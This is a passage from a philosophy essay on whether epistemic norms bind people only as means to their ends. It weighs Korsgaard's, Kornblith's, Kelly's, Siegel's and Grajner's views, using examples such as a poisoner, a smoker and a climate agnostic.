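The objection is stronger when we apply it to belief. Korsgaard (2024) says that the instrumental principle requires people to take the means to an end only if both the end and the means are at least permissible. A poisoner's end isn't permissible, so his plan gives him no reason to find out which bottle contains the arsenic. But the label on the bottle is as much evidence for him as for a nurse, and he would make an epistemic mistake if he ignored it. Kornblith could say that a wicked aim is enough to give him a reason to heed the evidence, or that the poisoner also has harmless aims, such as not drinking the arsenic himself. Kelly would say that, whatever the poisoner's aims are, the label gives him a reason to believe that the bottle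 contains arsenic.

An instrumentalist about epistemic norms can adopt the change McGrath suggested to Kornblith's account and start from aims that people have reason to have, perhaps health, friendship and the welfare of their children. So someone can agree with Korsgaard that what people ought to do doesn't follow just from what they want, and still think that epistemic norms bind us because they are useful. Korsgaard would need a separate argument that only the value of humanity makes ends worth pursuing.

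### Whether we need evidence before we can choose means

The philosopher Harvey Siegel argues that instrumentalism defeats itself for a different reason. Wrenn explains the argument in *Hypothetical and Categorical Epistemic Normativity* using Mark, a smoker who wants better health. Stopping would improve his health, but suppose he doesn't believe this, or believes it for bad reasons. Siegel thinks it would then be irrational for Mark to follow the rule "To improve your health, stop smoking." On Siegel's view, the rule binds Mark only if he is justified in believing that stopping will help.

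Suppose that epistemic norms are hypothetical too. A norm of trusting large medical studies would then bind Mark only if he were justified in believing that trusting them serves his ends. To be justified in that belief, he would have to follow a second norm, which would bind him only if he were justified in believing that following it serves his ends, and so on forever. Siegel concludes that some epistemic norms must bind people whatever their ends are. Kelly also argued that instrumental reasoning depends on epistemic reasons, since a person needs grounds for believing that something is a means to an end.

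Wrenn answers that this regress assumes Mark's belief can be justified only if an epistemic norm *binds* him. On his view, Mark's belief may meet the standard for justification even if Mark has no obligation to meet it. Wrenn supports this with an example from the philosopher William Alston. Suppose a man's culture predicts harvests by reading tea leaves and has strong taboos against questioning the practice. If he concludes from the leaves that next year's harvest will be small, his belief is unjustified, but it would be silly to blame him for it.

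The example isn't decisive, because the man might have violated an obligation and have a good excuse. But Wrenn doesn't need it to be, because Siegel wants to show that instrumentalism is self-defeating. Siegel therefore can't assume that justified belief requires a binding norm, since instrumentalists can consistently deny that it does.

An instrumentalist could also deny that Mark needs to be justified to have a reason to stop smoking. If stopping would in fact improve his health, perhaps he has a reason to stop even if nobody has told him that it would. Williams took a similar view of the man who mistakes petrol for gin. On this view, Mark's evidence affects how rational it is for him to stop, but his reason comes from the effects of smoking, so Siegel's regress doesn't start.

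The argument gives us good grounds for thinking that goals don't create the relation between evidence and what it supports. If medical studies supported a conclusion only because it was useful to treat them as supporting it, we would need evidence that this was useful, and the same question would arise about that evidence. But the argument doesn't refute instrumentalism about the source of epistemic norms, because instrumentalists such as Leite already accept that evidence supports conclusions regardless of what anyone wants.

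The argument also limits how instrumentalists can answer Korsgaard. Some philosophers make the instrumental principle independent of morality by connecting it with belief. Wallace traces it to a requirement that a person's beliefs be consistent. The smoker believes he can carry out his plan to buy cigarettes, but also that he can't do it without his wallet and that he isn't taking it. On Kong's reading of Kant, instrumental reason depends partly on standards of good theoretical thinking. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, another defence of Kant, likewise treats the question of which means would work as a theoretical one.

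Wallace's answer is that people ought to take the means to their ends because they ought to have consistent beliefs. An epistemic instrumentalist can't simply borrow this answer, because she thinks people ought to have consistent beliefs as a means to their ends, so her explanation would be circular. She has to explain the authority of ends in some other way, for example by arguing that some of them are worth pursuing.

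### What the regress requires

Suppose the husband with the hotel receipts starts the reflective regress by asking why he should believe in the affair. A friend tells him that the receipts are strong evidence. He asks why he should care about evidence, and she says that he needs an accurate view of his marriage to decide what to do. He can then ask why it matters that he decides well.

Korsgaard says in her lectures on the sources of normativity that such questions become urgent when doing the right thing would mean sacrificing our lives or giving up what makes them good. A person in that position wants an explanation of why the act is right that won't undermine her conviction that it is, and Korsgaard thinks only an unconditional reason will satisfy her. Grajner applies the same requirement to belief. But following the evidence rarely involves the kind of sacrifice that made an unconditional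 reason seem necessary. The husband may lose his marriage, but nobody needs an unconditional reason to accept that it is raining.

A chain of justifications has to reach something that isn't merely a means. If money mattered only because it buys food, food only because it gives us strength, and strength only because it lets us earn money, none of them would matter. But something can be worth having for its own sake without being unconditionally valuable. For example, friends may play cards for the sake of the game, although the game wouldn't be worth playing if they didn't enjoy it. In *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983), Korsgaard herself distinguished whether we value something as an end or as a means from whether it has its value in itself or from another source. Langton starts her discussion of intrinsic value from this distinction.

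Grajner doesn't separate these distinctions when he says that the need for practical reasoning gives people only an "instrumental or conditional reason" to follow epistemic norms. If you need accurate beliefs to get to your friend's house on time, and the evening there is worth having for its own sake, the chain of means and ends has already reached something that isn't a means. He would need a further argument to show that the chain must continue to something unconditional.

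Korsgaard further argues that the evening gets its value from the people who value it, so they must matter. The philosopher L. Nandi Theunissen agrees that people matter but explains this differently in *The Value of Humanity* (2020). On her view, good things are good because they can benefit someone, and people are good because they can benefit themselves and one another. The card game is good for the players, who are also good for each other. Value then depends on who or what can benefit someone, and nothing needs to be unconditionally valuable.

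Korsgaard could ask why benefiting someone matters unless that person already matters. Theunissen's explanation looks circular, but unlike the circle of money, food and strength, it includes people whose lives can go well or badly. It also suits instrumentalists, who can say how accurate beliefs benefit people. But it doesn't help them with Lee, who is agnostic about climate change, because believing what his evidence supports would benefit neither him nor anyone else.

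The questions might also end in something that nobody who acts can give up. In 2024, Korsgaard repeated her example of a person who knows that a device in her brain will determine all her thoughts today. She decides to work, then realises the device made her decide this. She rebels and decides to go shopping, but the device must have caused that decision too. Trying to outguess it can't help her choose, so she has to ignore it and decide as if she were free. Korsgaard argues that because we have to see ourselves as free when we act, we must also see the principles of practical reason as binding.

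This might end someone's doubts while she is deciding what to do, but it supports only what she must assume to decide. For example, she may need to trust her evidence about whether the shops are open, but she doesn't need to form a belief about Bertrand Russell's left hand. She could also ask whether an assumption is true even if she can't avoid making it. Korsgaard replies that from a practical point of view there is nothing more to prove.

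### Agency or humanity

Grajner ends the regress at humanity because he thinks agency is merely useful, but Korsgaard's regress seems to end in agency. As Kong summarises it, people who take the means to their ends discover that what they really value is their capacity to govern themselves by principles. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* quotes a passage where Korsgaard identifies humanity with "your power of rational choice" and calls it the condition of all value. If humanity is this power, it can't be unconditionally valuable while agency is merely useful.

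Grajner could distinguish the value of an ability from the value of using it. Deciding to fetch a coffee may be worth no more than the coffee, even if the ability to make decisions is valuable in itself. But the value of an ability mainly gives a person reason to protect it, and one careless belief about when the café closes won't damage anyone's ability to reason. Grajner would then face McGrath's objection to instrumentalists who appeal to habits, that the value of a general ability gives only a weak reason on a particular occasion.

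Alternatively, humanity might include more than rational agency, such as the ability to love or to live a happy life. It is easier to believe that this broader humanity is valuable in itself. But it would then include the love that keeps a father from believing that his son cheated, and the more humanity includes, the harder it is to see why its value should give us reason to put evidence before loyalty.

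Grajner could instead accept that humanity is rational agency and withdraw his claim that agency is only useful. He could then say that people need to follow the evidence to act, and that their capacity to act is unconditionally valuable. This would combine an instrumentalist explanation of why truth matters with Grajner's claim that humanity is unconditionally valuable, and it would connect to evidence more clearly than his appeal to identity does. But he would have to drop his objection that Andow and Cohen rely on the unexplained value of rational agency, and accept that the argument covers only beliefs that matter to someone's agency, which leaves out Lee's belief about the climate.

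### Stopping at the evidence

The questions could stop much sooner. If Lee asks why he should believe that humans are changing the climate, a friend can show him the temperature records. If he then asks why the records are a reason to believe it, Kelly would say that to be evidence for a claim is simply to be a reason to believe it. Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon similarly hold that some facts count in favour of an attitude, and that we don't need to derive this from anything more basic. On this view, Lee's reason is as strong as his evidence, whatever he wants and however he thinks of himself.

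Korsgaard objects that realists about reasons only declare that some things have authority. *Metaethics and Its Discontents* (2012) explains that she is rejecting "substantive" realism, which says that questions about what we should do have correct answers because there are normative facts or entities for the questions to be about. She doesn't object to the idea that these questions have correct answers. Someone can think that the temperature records are a reason for belief without supposing an extra entity behind them.

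Her complaint that such realists can't explain motivation is also weaker for belief than for action. Ruth can see that she ought to go to the dentist and still stay at home, but someone who sees that the evidence settles a question has usually formed the belief already. There are exceptions, and Lee may be one, but his case is just as difficult for anyone who tries to explain his motivation by his self-conception or his goals.

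Grajner can't criticise Kelly simply for stopping the series of "why" questions without further explanation, because he does the same when he reaches the value of humanity. He could say that humanity is a more natural place to stop. This is somewhat plausible, because "Why does it matter what happens to people?" sounds more like despair than a sensible question, unlike "Why should I care about evidence?" But even if a neutral reader agrees that people matter, Grajner still has to show that this is why Lee should believe what the records indicate.

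Kornblith thinks we need no special stopping point, because everyone values something, and he isn't convinced that any account could provide more. R. M. Hare once argued similarly about values in general. As Parfit (2006) recounts, Hare told a friend that to say something matters is to express concern about it. The friend was concerned about several things, as is everyone except a few characters in existentialist novels, so Hare concluded that nobody can overthrow values as a whole.

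Neither Hare's argument nor Kornblith's resolves the doubt of someone who cares about things but wonders whether they are worth caring about. A man who has spent years planning revenge may know exactly how accurate beliefs would help him, yet begin to doubt that revenge is worth pursuing. His desire for revenge can't settle that doubt, because it is what he is questioning.

Most people have no such doubt about most of their ends. If Ruth asks why she should trust the X-ray of her tooth, her dentist can tell her that she might otherwise lose a tooth that could be saved. She seems to have no further question that only the value of humanity could answer. Lee can't get such an answer, because nothing he cares about depends on the climate records. A reader who is sure that the records still give Lee a strong reason to believe has good grounds for stopping where Kelly does. But the regress doesn't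 help a reader who isn't sure, because it can end in what people have reason to care about just as well as in the evidence.
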